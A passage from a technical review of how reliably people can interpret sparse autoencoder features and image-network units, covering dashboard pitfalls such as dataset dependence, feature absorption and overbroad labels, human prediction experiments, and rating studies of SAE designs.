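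Some of BERT's directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers tested whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This held for between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% across all four sources.

SAE features may be less prone to this illusion, because they are inactive on most text and researchers train SAEs on broad collections of text. Some features pass a demanding test. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It also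 responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

That is one feature, chosen because it was easy to interpret. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the labels of about 250 features from each of two language models on several bodies of text. Average scores barely changed from one body of text to another. On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. But the scores of individual features changed so much that only 15% of the variation on that model reflected stable differences between features. On the larger model, the share was 41%.

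A feature could reasonably score differently on Wikipedia and on code if it specialises in one of them. That explanation fits less well for two general web collections, yet van der Ben and colleagues found that the ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped less than chance would predict with the ten best on the other. Drawing new examples from the same collection also changed the rankings, so some of the apparent dependence on the dataset is probably noise from small samples. A good score from one set of examples is therefore weak evidence about a particular feature. The study measured scores rather than meanings, and the wording of the labels stayed similar throughout, so it didn't show features changing their apparent meaning as neuron 221 did.

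Dashboards could expose dataset dependence by showing top examples from several sources side by side, which is close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Stating how much text the software searched would also help. When Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% of the features never activated. On a different collection, closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. Whatever sources a dashboard uses, a feature could still have a further meaning in text they leave out, such as private conversations with a deployed model.

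### The strongest activations are unusually clean

Even within a single source, a feature's top examples don't represent its full range of activations. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the labels of four features matched the text, using about 1,000 activations per feature and a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the activating text). The labels fit strong activations very well, but the fit worsened as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure responds strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

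Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why a feature's weaker examples may not fit its label. The model may represent lower confidence with weaker activations, or the feature may respond a little to ideas near its main subject. The SAE may have separated two features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations. These causes look the same on a dashboard, so weaker examples can show that a label doesn't fit the feature's whole activation range, but not why.

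Templeton and colleagues are not very worried, and repeat Bricken and colleagues' point that the largest activations affect the model most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested that idea on an image classifier. They switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much the classifier's results changed on each of 50,000 images. For the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, the change was about nine times the average. But together those images accounted for only 0.26% of the neuron's total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for just 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based on its top images would have missed the dogs.

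These percentages don't carry over to SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all inputs, whereas an ordinary vision neuron can respond to some extent to many images. But for SAE features too, weak activations can matter more in total than strong ones because there are so many of them, even though a strong activation can matter more individually.

How the software samples examples determines how much of this a reader sees. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, with activations from 0 to 10. In this invented case, 900 of the firings are below 2, another 90 are between 2 and 6, and only 10 are above 6. A dashboard has room for ten examples:

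- If it shows the ten strongest, none come from the weak 90% of firings.
- If it divides the range into five equal intervals and takes two examples from each, two come from the weak 90%.
- If it sorts the firings by strength, divides them into ten groups of 100 and takes one from each, nine come from the weak 90%.

All three displays are accurate, but they could easily lead to three different labels. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling examples from the whole range, rather than only the strongest, improved the label for one feature and worsened it for another. A language model given only the strongest examples labeled the first feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The second feature was about food. The strongest examples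 produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

Over more than 500 features, these gains and losses largely cancelled out. The median detection score was 0.72 for labels from top examples and 0.74 for labels from the whole range. An interface should show both sets of examples separately, so that readers can see the main pattern and then check how far it holds as activations weaken. Labelling pipelines already combine the two. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that supplies up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's activations. Even with a histogram showing which examples are typical, readers would need to intervene on the model to learn whether the weak activations affect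 its output.

### Texts that should activate the feature but don't

Sampling the whole activation range cannot reveal low sensitivity, because a text that the feature misses has no activation to sample. Tian and colleagues measured how often features miss texts by testing them on imitations of their examples. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 short snippets that activated the feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and had the model write ten new texts like them.

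Most features did well, but some that looked highly interpretable did not. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts resembling their own examples, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. The 1,347 features came from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B.

A feature would also score badly if GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check for this, annotators compared 102 texts with examples from the relevant features, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the real examples and only one "unrelated". They rated 83% of the texts that did activate the feature indistinguishable. The annotators did reject poor matches, rating all 16 texts written for some other feature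 as unrelated or weakly related.

The true rate of low sensitivity could be higher or lower than 6%. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and any that often stopped activating when the researchers cut their examples to ten tokens on either side. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from this SAE remained, and the sensitivity of the rest is unknown. Some of the 82 features may also be perfectly consistent but track a property that people can't see in a short snippet. Templeton and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why they found sensitivity hard to measure. In either case, if a feature labeled "harmful requests" misses half of them, an alarm built on it will miss those requests too.

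Dashboards could show the generated texts next to the real examples and mark the ones that failed. Users can also look for misses by typing new text, but they may need many attempts if the feature misses only a few specific words.

### Why features miss what they should catch

Average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger. Tian and colleagues found averages of 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Feature splitting and feature absorption probably explain part of the decline.

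Splitting occurs when a larger SAE divides one feature of a smaller SAE into several narrower ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet that became two features in the middle-sized SAE and eleven in the largest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found one feature in Gemma Scope for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A reader who sees only the lowercase feature might label it "starts with L". The label would fit every example but miss the restriction to lowercase.

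This kind of split does little harm once someone notices it, and showing similar features together would make it easier to notice. But labels can't always capture how features divide up a subject. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* also describes five features from a single SAE, each labeled with a different aspect of coffee. The researchers wrote phrases to match each label and expected each feature to respond most to its own. Instead, the features responded to phrases from all five groups, with no clear preference.

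Absorption makes a feature miss cases that are much harder to guess. Chanin and colleagues studied a *Gemma Scope* feature that appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fires on every such word and on nothing else. But it does not fire on "short". A different feature, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

The SAE's training objective rewards this arrangement. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{d}$ the direction for the word "short", so that the activation vector for "short" contains $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{d}$. If the SAE has a separate feature for each direction, both features have to fire on "short", and the penalty for active features is $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature's direction is instead $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{d}$, the S feature can stay off. The reconstruction is equally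 good, but the penalty is only $\lambda$. Nothing changes for other S words, so training favours an S feature that fires on them but not on "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. To confirm that absorption had also happened in Gemma, they switched off the "short" feature, which made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

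They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger SAEs and in those that allow fewer active features at a time. The missing Arabic prefix "al-" that Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 may be another case, but nobody ran the tests needed to confirm it.

Someone who tests the S feature on "snake", "sun" and "silver" will probably conclude that it works. A list of all active features, which most SAEfarer participants wanted, would help if the user happened to try "short". The top examples of the "short" feature would all contain that word, so they would not reveal that the feature also carries the first letter. Establishing this required an intervention on the model.

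### Labels that fit almost anything

A broad label can fit all of a feature's activating examples simply because it fits most text. If a label fits 90% of ordinary passages, ten passages drawn at random will all fit it about a third of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). If it fits 1% of passages, the chance is $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. Ten fitting examples are therefore strong evidence for a narrow label like "Space Shuttle" but very little evidence for a broad one like "nouns and descriptive phrases".

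Automatic labels can be too broad. Paulo and colleagues show one that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which describes something in most English sentences. Another feature fires on linking verbs such as "is" only in certain contexts, but its label doesn't identify those contexts. Using this label, a judge model scored 0.90 at recognising whether the right words were marked in a passage, but only 0.43, worse than chance, at deciding which whole passages activate the feature.

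Labelling models seem to give vague descriptions when they can't find a pattern. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that its method tends to produce labels such as "patterned items" when a neuron is polysemantic or has no clear meaning. People may do the same, particularly with features that are better described by their effect on the model's output. Vague labels also proved less useful than the examples behind them. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the instructions for their writing model in preliminary trials, a smaller share of the new texts activated the features. They attribute this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

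On an ordinary dashboard, a broad label looks better than a precise one because it never conflicts with an example. If the dashboard also showed random passages that don't activate the feature, readers could reject the broadest labels, which would fit those passages too. But they would still miss labels that are only moderately too broad. For example, very few random passages mention coffee, so readers couldn't use them to tell whether a feature responds to all coffee or only to espresso. They would need passages chosen because they mention coffee but not espresso.

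### Seeing patterns in noise

People also find patterns where none exist. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences, and both did in four of those. A few of these patterns may have been real, because sentences from the same source often share topics. The annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another recorded 23 in 40 sets. Someone working alone on a dashboard can't tell whether they see patterns more readily than other people do.

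The chance patterns were weaker, covering about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with nearly seven for neurons. Asking users to mark every example that fits their label, rather than judge the set as a whole, would make that difference visible. An interface could also include random sets without telling users, to measure how often each user finds meaning in noise. This check would not fix the problem with random directions in BERT, where the examples really did resemble each other but the direction still had no consistent meaning.

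Once people have a label in mind, confirmation bias may keep them from giving it up, though the evidence for this is less direct. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) argues that people who examine machine-learned rules will pick out those that support what they already believe, but it draws on psychology experiments rather than tests with such rules. In one of those experiments, instructions to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis cut the rate of a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%. *HIVE* (2021) measured confirmation bias with AI explanations and found that people tended to believe an image classifier's predictions even when the predictions were wrong. However, its participants were judging predictions, not the meanings of neurons or features. It is plausible that people defend feature labels in the same way, but the argument for this is so far mostly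 by analogy.

The 2018 review also describes a related habit, the positive test strategy, in which people test an idea mainly on cases where they expect it to hold. This habit helps users find gaps in a feature's sensitivity, since typing in more S words could show them that the feature doesn't fire on "short". But it can't reveal that a label is too narrow. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, which suggested the label "typos in code". Further tests on misspelled variables would probably all have agreed with that label. Instead, the researchers tried a misspelled word in ordinary English, where the feature didn't fire, and a correctly spelled line of code that divided by zero, where it did. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, though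 they suspect that other features cover errors it misses.

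## Can people predict what will activate a feature?

The label "typos in code" failed because the feature fired on inputs where anyone who believed the label would have expected it not to. Researchers can test people with the same kind of check by showing them the evidence for a unit, asking which new inputs will activate it, and comparing their answers with the real activations. Researchers did this in a series of experiments between 2020 and 2023, using ordinary units in image classifiers. Those networks are now old, and the units weren't SAE features. But the researchers changed what participants saw and measured whether their answers became more accurate, which the ConceptViz and SAEfarer studies did not do.

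### How the forced-choice task works

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict what activates units of GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. Each unit responds to some visual pattern wherever that pattern appears in a picture, and the unit's activation is its average response across the whole picture.

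On each trial, the participant sees reference images for one unit. In the fullest version of the display, nine images on one side of the screen activate the unit very strongly, and nine on the other side activate it very weakly. Two new photographs, called query images, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit strongly by clicking one of three confidence levels next to it, and the screen then shows which image was right.

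Guessing gives 50% correct, so a score of 60% or 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose someone knows the answer on a share $k$ of trials and guesses on the rest. Their accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 2a - 1$$

On that assumption, someone with 92% accuracy knows the answer 84% of the time, and someone with 67% accuracy knows it only 34% of the time. The conversion is rough because people also have hunches that are right more often than random guesses.

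Borowski and colleagues wanted to find the best performance people could reach, so they made the choice easy. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the unit, and always took the strong query from the top 110 and the weak one from the bottom 20.

### Photographs, synthetic images and the number of examples

The experiments compared two kinds of reference image: ordinary photographs, the equivalent of a dashboard's top-activating examples, and synthetic images. Software makes a synthetic image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Synthetic images seemed promising because they might contain only what the unit responds to. In photographs, dog eyes nearly always appear on dog faces, so it is hard to tell which of the two a unit responds to.

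Photographs were more useful than synthetic images. In the first experiment, ten people who knew about image networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly on 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and were close to chance with no reference images. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

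The second experiment tested four displays with 23 participants and 80 units. Each display showed one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. Participants were right 73% of the time with one strongly activating photograph and 91% of the time with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs. With synthetic images, the same change raised accuracy only from 64% to 72%. Adding more examples and adding weakly activating ones each tended to help, and participants were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images in all four displays.

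An 18-point gain is large for a change that requires only extra screen space, but some of it may not reflect a better understanding of what activates the unit. A few participants said they worked by elimination, so when one query image clearly resembled the weak references, they chose the other. This is a sensible strategy for choosing between two images, but it wouldn't help someone judge a single new image.

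Ten of the 23 participants were experts, meaning they at least knew about this kind of network, and 13 were lay people. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. With so few people, they could have missed a modest difference, but a large advantage for experts is unlikely. Lay participants needed only a simple explanation, which described the strong references as a computer program's "favorite images". Many of them said that seeing the right answer after each trial helped them learn new strategies. Someone typing text into a dashboard could get similar feedback if they predict the activation before looking at it.

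People's accuracy on a unit also depended on the type of image they saw. For one unit, four of ten people chose correctly with synthetic images and nine of ten with photographs. For another, more people chose correctly with synthetic images. Ten answers per unit is a small sample, but these results suggest that a feature may have a meaning even if a user can't make sense of it in one display.

### Less extreme test images

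These scores came from an easy version of the task, and later work showed that the difficulty matters. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task online with nine image models and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

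The main question was whether people find the units of newer and larger models easier to predict. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. With photographs, people were about 80% accurate for every model, and none was easier than GoogLeNet, the oldest model.

For two of the models, the researchers then made the query images less extreme while leaving the references unchanged. In the mildest version, the strong query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so it still activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs did. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had predicted well in the easy version were not reliably the more predictable ones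 when the queries were less extreme.

The harder versions could be unfair for units that respond to more than one kind of image. With a unit like Oikarinen and Weng's snow-and-dog neuron, nobody could learn about the dogs from nine pictures of snow. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for such mixtures by plotting the activations, which tapered off smoothly with no separate peaks. This is somewhat reassuring, but two kinds of image could overlap in strength and still produce a smooth curve. Whether or not a unit is mixed, its strongest examples give dashboard users a poor idea of what it does on inputs that activate it slightly less.

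The easy version doesn't penalise an overly broad idea of what a unit responds to. Someone who thinks a unit for spaniels responds to all dogs will still choose correctly between a spaniel and a lorry. Detection scores have the same problem when the texts that don't activate the unit are drawn at random.

People can also do well without forming any clear idea of what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised by participants' correct answers, because they couldn't see how anyone had reached them. Some participants may have just picked the image that looked most like the references. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, wrote a program that uses a standard measure of visual similarity to choose the query image most similar to any of the nine strong references. They compared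 its choices with those of the people in the 2023 experiment. For units in a model's early layers, which mostly respond to colours and textures, agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program matched people less well in later layers, so visual similarity probably doesn't explain most of their success there.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

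*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task, in which general resemblance to the reference images would not help. The query images were two copies of the same photograph, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other, where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is still visible.

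The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, two experts and more than 12,000 trials on units from nine layers of GoogLeNet. Each worker saw one of five displays:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no references

People were right 60% of the time with no references and 66% or 67% of the time with any of the four kinds of reference. The differences between the four kinds were not significant. By the rough conversion above, references raised the share of trials on which people knew the answer from 20% to about 34%.

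That is a small gain from nine carefully chosen images, and some of what people knew had nothing to do with the unit. A rule that always keeps the main object visible scored 63%, as did a rule that covers the less varied part of the picture, and neither uses the reference images. Participants' choices also agreed best with a model of where people tend to look in a picture, which suggests that many participants judged by what stood out.

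The two experts, who had designed the experiment, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. The task itself probably caused some of the difficulty. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares affected the activation very differently, so on some trials there may have been little difference for anyone to see.

People did no better with the blurred photographs than with plain ones, even though the blurring showed which part of each reference image mattered, much as a dashboard highlights the responsible token. They could see where the unit responded, but not which property of that place it responded to. Highlighting may be more informative in text, because a token is already a single word or word fragment, but designers shouldn't assume so.

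### Better synthetic images

The older method of making synthetic images often produces repetitive patterns in large modern networks. Two more recent methods try to make the images easier to understand. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the amounts of coarse and fine detail at the average for real photographs and adjusts only how that detail is arranged.

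They tested it with the same kind of covered photographs. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no reference images scored 83%. One of the two squares often covered only background, so people could guess the answer without knowing about the unit. The researchers then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. They might have credited the easy answers to the reference images if they hadn't also tested people who saw none.

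The main study recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 174. Each participant was in one of four groups, which saw older synthetic images, MACO images, MACO images with the less important areas faded out, or no reference images. Everyone completed 57 trials covering 19 units in each of three networks. All the units came from the output layer, where each stands for a known category such as "broccoli" or "computer mouse".

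People who saw plain MACO images had about 2.5 times the odds of choosing correctly as people who saw no references, and people who saw the faded version had about twice the odds. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without references would be right about 79% of the time with plain MACO images and 75% with the faded ones. The two versions did not differ significantly, so this is a second case in which directing people's attention to the important area didn't measurably help.

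The older synthetic images produced no significant improvement over having no references. But the estimated benefit would take the same person from 60% to about 66%, which is close to what the 2021 experiment found, so the two results are more consistent than they appear from the significance tests.

Fel and colleagues didn't include a group that saw photographs, so they showed that MACO images are better than older synthetic images, but not that they are better than the ordinary examples on a dashboard, which are easier to obtain. They also tested output units, which makes the result hard to extend to a network's internal units, since those don't correspond to categories people already know.

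They removed the other 17 participants for scoring significantly below chance. Even if all 191 people had guessed, fewer than ten should have scored that low. Some of the 17 must therefore have been consistently wrong, perhaps because they misread the question or settled on a wrong idea of what the units respond to. Removing people who misread the question makes sense, but a study of validation needs to keep anyone who confidently applies a wrong meaning, because that is the error it is meant to measure.

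*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until activations inside the network follow the same distribution as they do for a set of real images, instead of pushing a unit's activation as high as possible. For an internal unit, the real images are the patches of photographs that activate it most. The method can also give less weight to activity that doesn't contribute to the unit, such as activity caused by the grass behind a bird when the unit detects the bird's beak. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL's images were more understandable than those of earlier methods, including MACO, in tests that included a user study.

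Using real images as a guide should prevent many of the strange patterns that confuse people. But a VITAL image then depends on which examples the software selected, so it can mislead people in the same way as a list of top examples.

Accuracy improved most in these experiments when participants saw photographs, and when they saw more of them alongside contrasting cases. The tasks differed in difficulty, so only the changes in accuracy within each row are comparable.

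| Change to the display | Task | Effect on accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs instead of synthetic images | Choose between two photographs | 82% to 92%; 72% to 91% in a second experiment | Borowski and colleagues |
| Nine strong and nine weak photographs instead of one strong | Choose between two photographs | 73% to 91% | Borowski and colleagues |
| The same change with synthetic images | Choose between two photographs | 64% to 72% | Borowski and colleagues |
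| Any references instead of none | Covered photograph | 60% to 66–67% | Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) |
| Blurring all but the key patch | Covered photograph | No measurable gain over plain photographs | Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) |
| MACO images instead of older synthetic images | Covered photograph | Odds of a correct choice 1.5 to 1.9 times as high | Fel and colleagues |

### Predicting two SAE features

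*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) asked people to predict SAE features directly, a more demanding task than choosing between two images. The SAE worked on the activity of an image model that had processed photographs of birds. Participants worked on two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, which took them 25 minutes on average.

For each feature, participants saw five photographs that activated it strongly. A grid divided each photograph into 16 patches, each labelled 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation. Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then saw ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random, and predicted the number for every patch, making 160 predictions per feature. The researchers used a simulation score, the correlation between predicted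 and real activations, to measure how well people did.

A language model from Google's Gemma family did the same two tasks without seeing the photographs. It worked from a short caption of each patch, written by another model.

| Feature | Mean score, 16 people | Standard deviation | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

Like Gemma, most people correctly named branches and water, but they predicted the activations less accurately. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their explanations were missing or very vague for both features, so the averages only cover people who had some idea of what they were looking for.

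With 16 people, the standard errors of the two averages are about 0.04 and 0.08, so Gemma's lead is too large to be explained by which people took part. It could still depend on which features the researchers picked. They chose two of the features with the strongest activations, and these seem to have been unusually easy for Gemma, since its average over 200 features of the same SAE was only 0.35, though on a finer scale. On a typical feature, both people and Gemma might do much worse, and the gap between them could be larger, smaller or reversed.

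The captions may also have given Gemma an advantage. They leave out visual detail, but a caption that mentions water, for example, spares the reader from having to spot it in a small square. The comparison would be fairer if some people were given the captions too.

The researchers also asked whether people and Gemma did well on the same photographs. For the 14 photographs they could use, the correlation between Gemma's scores and people's scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. That interval is too wide to tell whether Gemma's scores could nearly replace a human test or would barely predict people's scores at all. Even a correlation of 0.87 would show only that the same photographs are easy or hard for both, not that either has the right meaning.

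The other six photographs didn't activate the relevant feature at all, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for them. Gemma correctly predicted zero throughout for four of the six, and 7 of the 16 people did better than that. The researchers later noticed that these seven had written more detailed descriptions than other participants. This is an informal observation about a few people, but it makes sense, because someone who wrote "rippled water surface" has more reason to answer zero than someone who wrote "background", which can be found in any photograph.

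### Why naming a concept is easier than predicting activations

People can name a concept just by finding something the examples have in common. To predict activations, they also need to know what the concept excludes and how strongly the feature activates on different instances of it, which a label like "water" doesn't specify.

A made-up example shows how much this can lower a score. Suppose 8 of a photograph's 16 patches show water, but the feature responds only to ripples. Three rippled patches have an activation of 2, two have an activation of 1, and the other eleven patches, including three of still water, have 0. Someone who has correctly named water gives a 2 to all eight water patches and a 0 to the rest, and scores 0.63. They would have scored 0.94 if they had realised that only ripples count and given a 2 to just the five rippled patches, even though two of those patches have an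 activation of 1.

In this example, most of the loss comes from misplacing the boundary, and little from misjudging the strength. Participants' actual answers suggest they had trouble with both. One participant thought that stronger wave patterns produced stronger activations. Another could see what separated a 0 from a 1, but couldn't tell a 1 from a 2. A third suspected that the "branches" feature responded to the bird's habitat or size.

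Five strong examples can't show whether a feature means "water", "rippled water" or "the area around a swimming bird", because all five fit every description. In a collection of bird photographs, where water nearly always appears around a bird, even dozens of examples might not be enough. People would need to see cases that distinguish these meanings, such as a still pond or a rippling flag.

People may also have made some errors for reasons other than misunderstanding the feature. An activation can depend on parts of the photograph outside the patch, just as it can depend on text outside a snippet. Predicting 320 numbers is also tedious, so some errors were probably lapses of attention. The study had no group that made predictions without seeing the examples, so it is hard to tell how much of people's scores of 0.51 and 0.63 came from the examples and how much from guessing that a feature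 in bird photographs might respond to the background.

### From image units to text features

The basic design carries over to text with little change. Researchers can show a reader examples of a feature, then ask which of two new passages activates it. The human test in *SAEExplainer* came close to this, but its annotators read written labels instead of studying examples. Some lessons from the image experiments should also apply to text. Researchers should include a group that sees no examples, because people can choose the right passage for reasons unrelated to the feature. They should also include some test passages that activate the feature only moderately, because accuracy on passages with extreme activations is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

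The benefit of contrasting examples is harder to reproduce with SAE features. Borowski and colleagues measured each image unit's activation before negative values were set to zero, so the images with the lowest activations could also be informative. For one unit, the photographs with the highest and lowest activations seemed to differ in whether their stripes were horizontal or vertical. An SAE feature's activation is exactly zero on nearly all text, so it has no distinct set of lowest-activating examples to show. The designer would have to choose hard negatives instead, and we can't learn from experiments on image units how well that works.

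The harder versions of the task need a similar change, because a text feature that is inactive on 99.9% of text has zero activation at the 85th, 95th and 99th percentiles. Researchers would have to take their moderate examples from the passages on which the feature fires.

Researchers designed SAEs to separate meanings, so SAE features might be easier to predict than ordinary units. A comparison by Klindt and colleagues gives some indirect support for this. They found directions by grouping similar activation vectors, and their program predicted those directions more accurately than it predicted individual neurons. No people took part in that comparison, and the program had matched people's choices only in early layers. SAE features are also usually active far less often than ordinary units, but that alone may not make them predictable. In their 2023 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues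 found no meaningful relationship between how rarely a unit was active and how easily people could predict it.

Adding more examples could also help less with text than with images, because people can take in 18 pictures almost at a glance but need minutes to read 18 passages, and may skim or stop early. Missing context, which hampered the SAEfarer participants, could lead even a reader who understands the feature correctly to make the wrong prediction.

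The finding that lay people do as well as experts needs the most caution. Almost anyone can recognise stripes, dogs or the colour yellow, but features in a language model can respond to errors in computer code, legal phrasing or grammar in a language the reader doesn't know. For those features, knowing the subject may matter more than knowing about neural networks, a possibility that Borowski and colleagues had no reason to test.

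## How reliable are ratings of whether a feature is interpretable?

Predicting activations is slow, so researchers who want to compare whole SAEs usually ask raters to look at a feature's dashboard and say whether the feature seems to have a meaning. Raters usually answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", often adding a short label to a "yes". Nobody checks whether these answers are correct, so a "yes" shows only that the rater found an interpretation they believed. The interpretation may be wrong, and a second person might not believe it.

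The better studies are blinded. Software draws features from all the SAEs being compared, shuffles them and hides where each one came from, so that raters can't favour the method they hope will win. Raters can still be too generous, though, and this can hide a real difference between SAEs even when they are equally generous to all of them. Suppose 60% of one SAE's features and 70% of another's are truly meaningful, and a rater says "yes" to all of those and to half of the rest. The rater will report 80% and 85%, shrinking the gap from ten points to five.

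### Anthropic's 14-point rubric

The rating study that did most to turn the field towards SAEs used a more detailed scale. For *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, Bricken and colleagues had one of the authors score features and neurons from their one-layer language model without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from a particular stretch of a unit's activation range, proposed an interpretation, and gave points for four things:

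| What the rater judged | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 3 |
| How consistently the activating text fits it | 5 |
| How well the promoted output words fit it | 3 |
| How specific it is | 3 |

The median rating was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A rating of 0 meant that the rater couldn't come up with any interpretation.

This scale is better than yes, maybe or no because raters have to look at the output words and vague labels lose points. The penalty for vagueness is small, though, since a label with no specificity can still get 11 points, one fewer than the median feature. The rubric also doesn't cover text on which the feature doesn't activate, so a feature with poor sensitivity can get full marks.

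A score of 0 could also change more easily than a score of 12. A unit gets 0 when the rater has no idea what it does, and a single good idea could raise its score most of the way up the scale. The neurons' scores therefore depended heavily on what the rater happened to think of, and with only one rater, we can't tell how often someone else would have thought of something.

### Comparing one SAE design with another

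In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used yes/maybe/no ratings to check that new SAE designs with better reconstructions weren't harder to interpret. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, April 2024) tested Gated SAEs, in which the encoder computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Raters judged 150 features from SAEs for the language model Pythia-2.8B and 192 from SAEs for Gemma-7B, half from Gated SAEs and half from ordinary ones.

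With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the Gated features averaged 0.13 higher than ordinary ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. That difference is equivalent to 13 in every 100 features moving up one step, such as from "maybe" to "yes". If the two designs were equally interpretable, a result at least this favourable to the Gated SAEs would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). Gated features are therefore probably no harder to interpret than ordinary ones, but it is unclear whether they are easier.

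*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024), a follow-up, compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings, 135 per design. The ratings showed no clear difference between the three designs.

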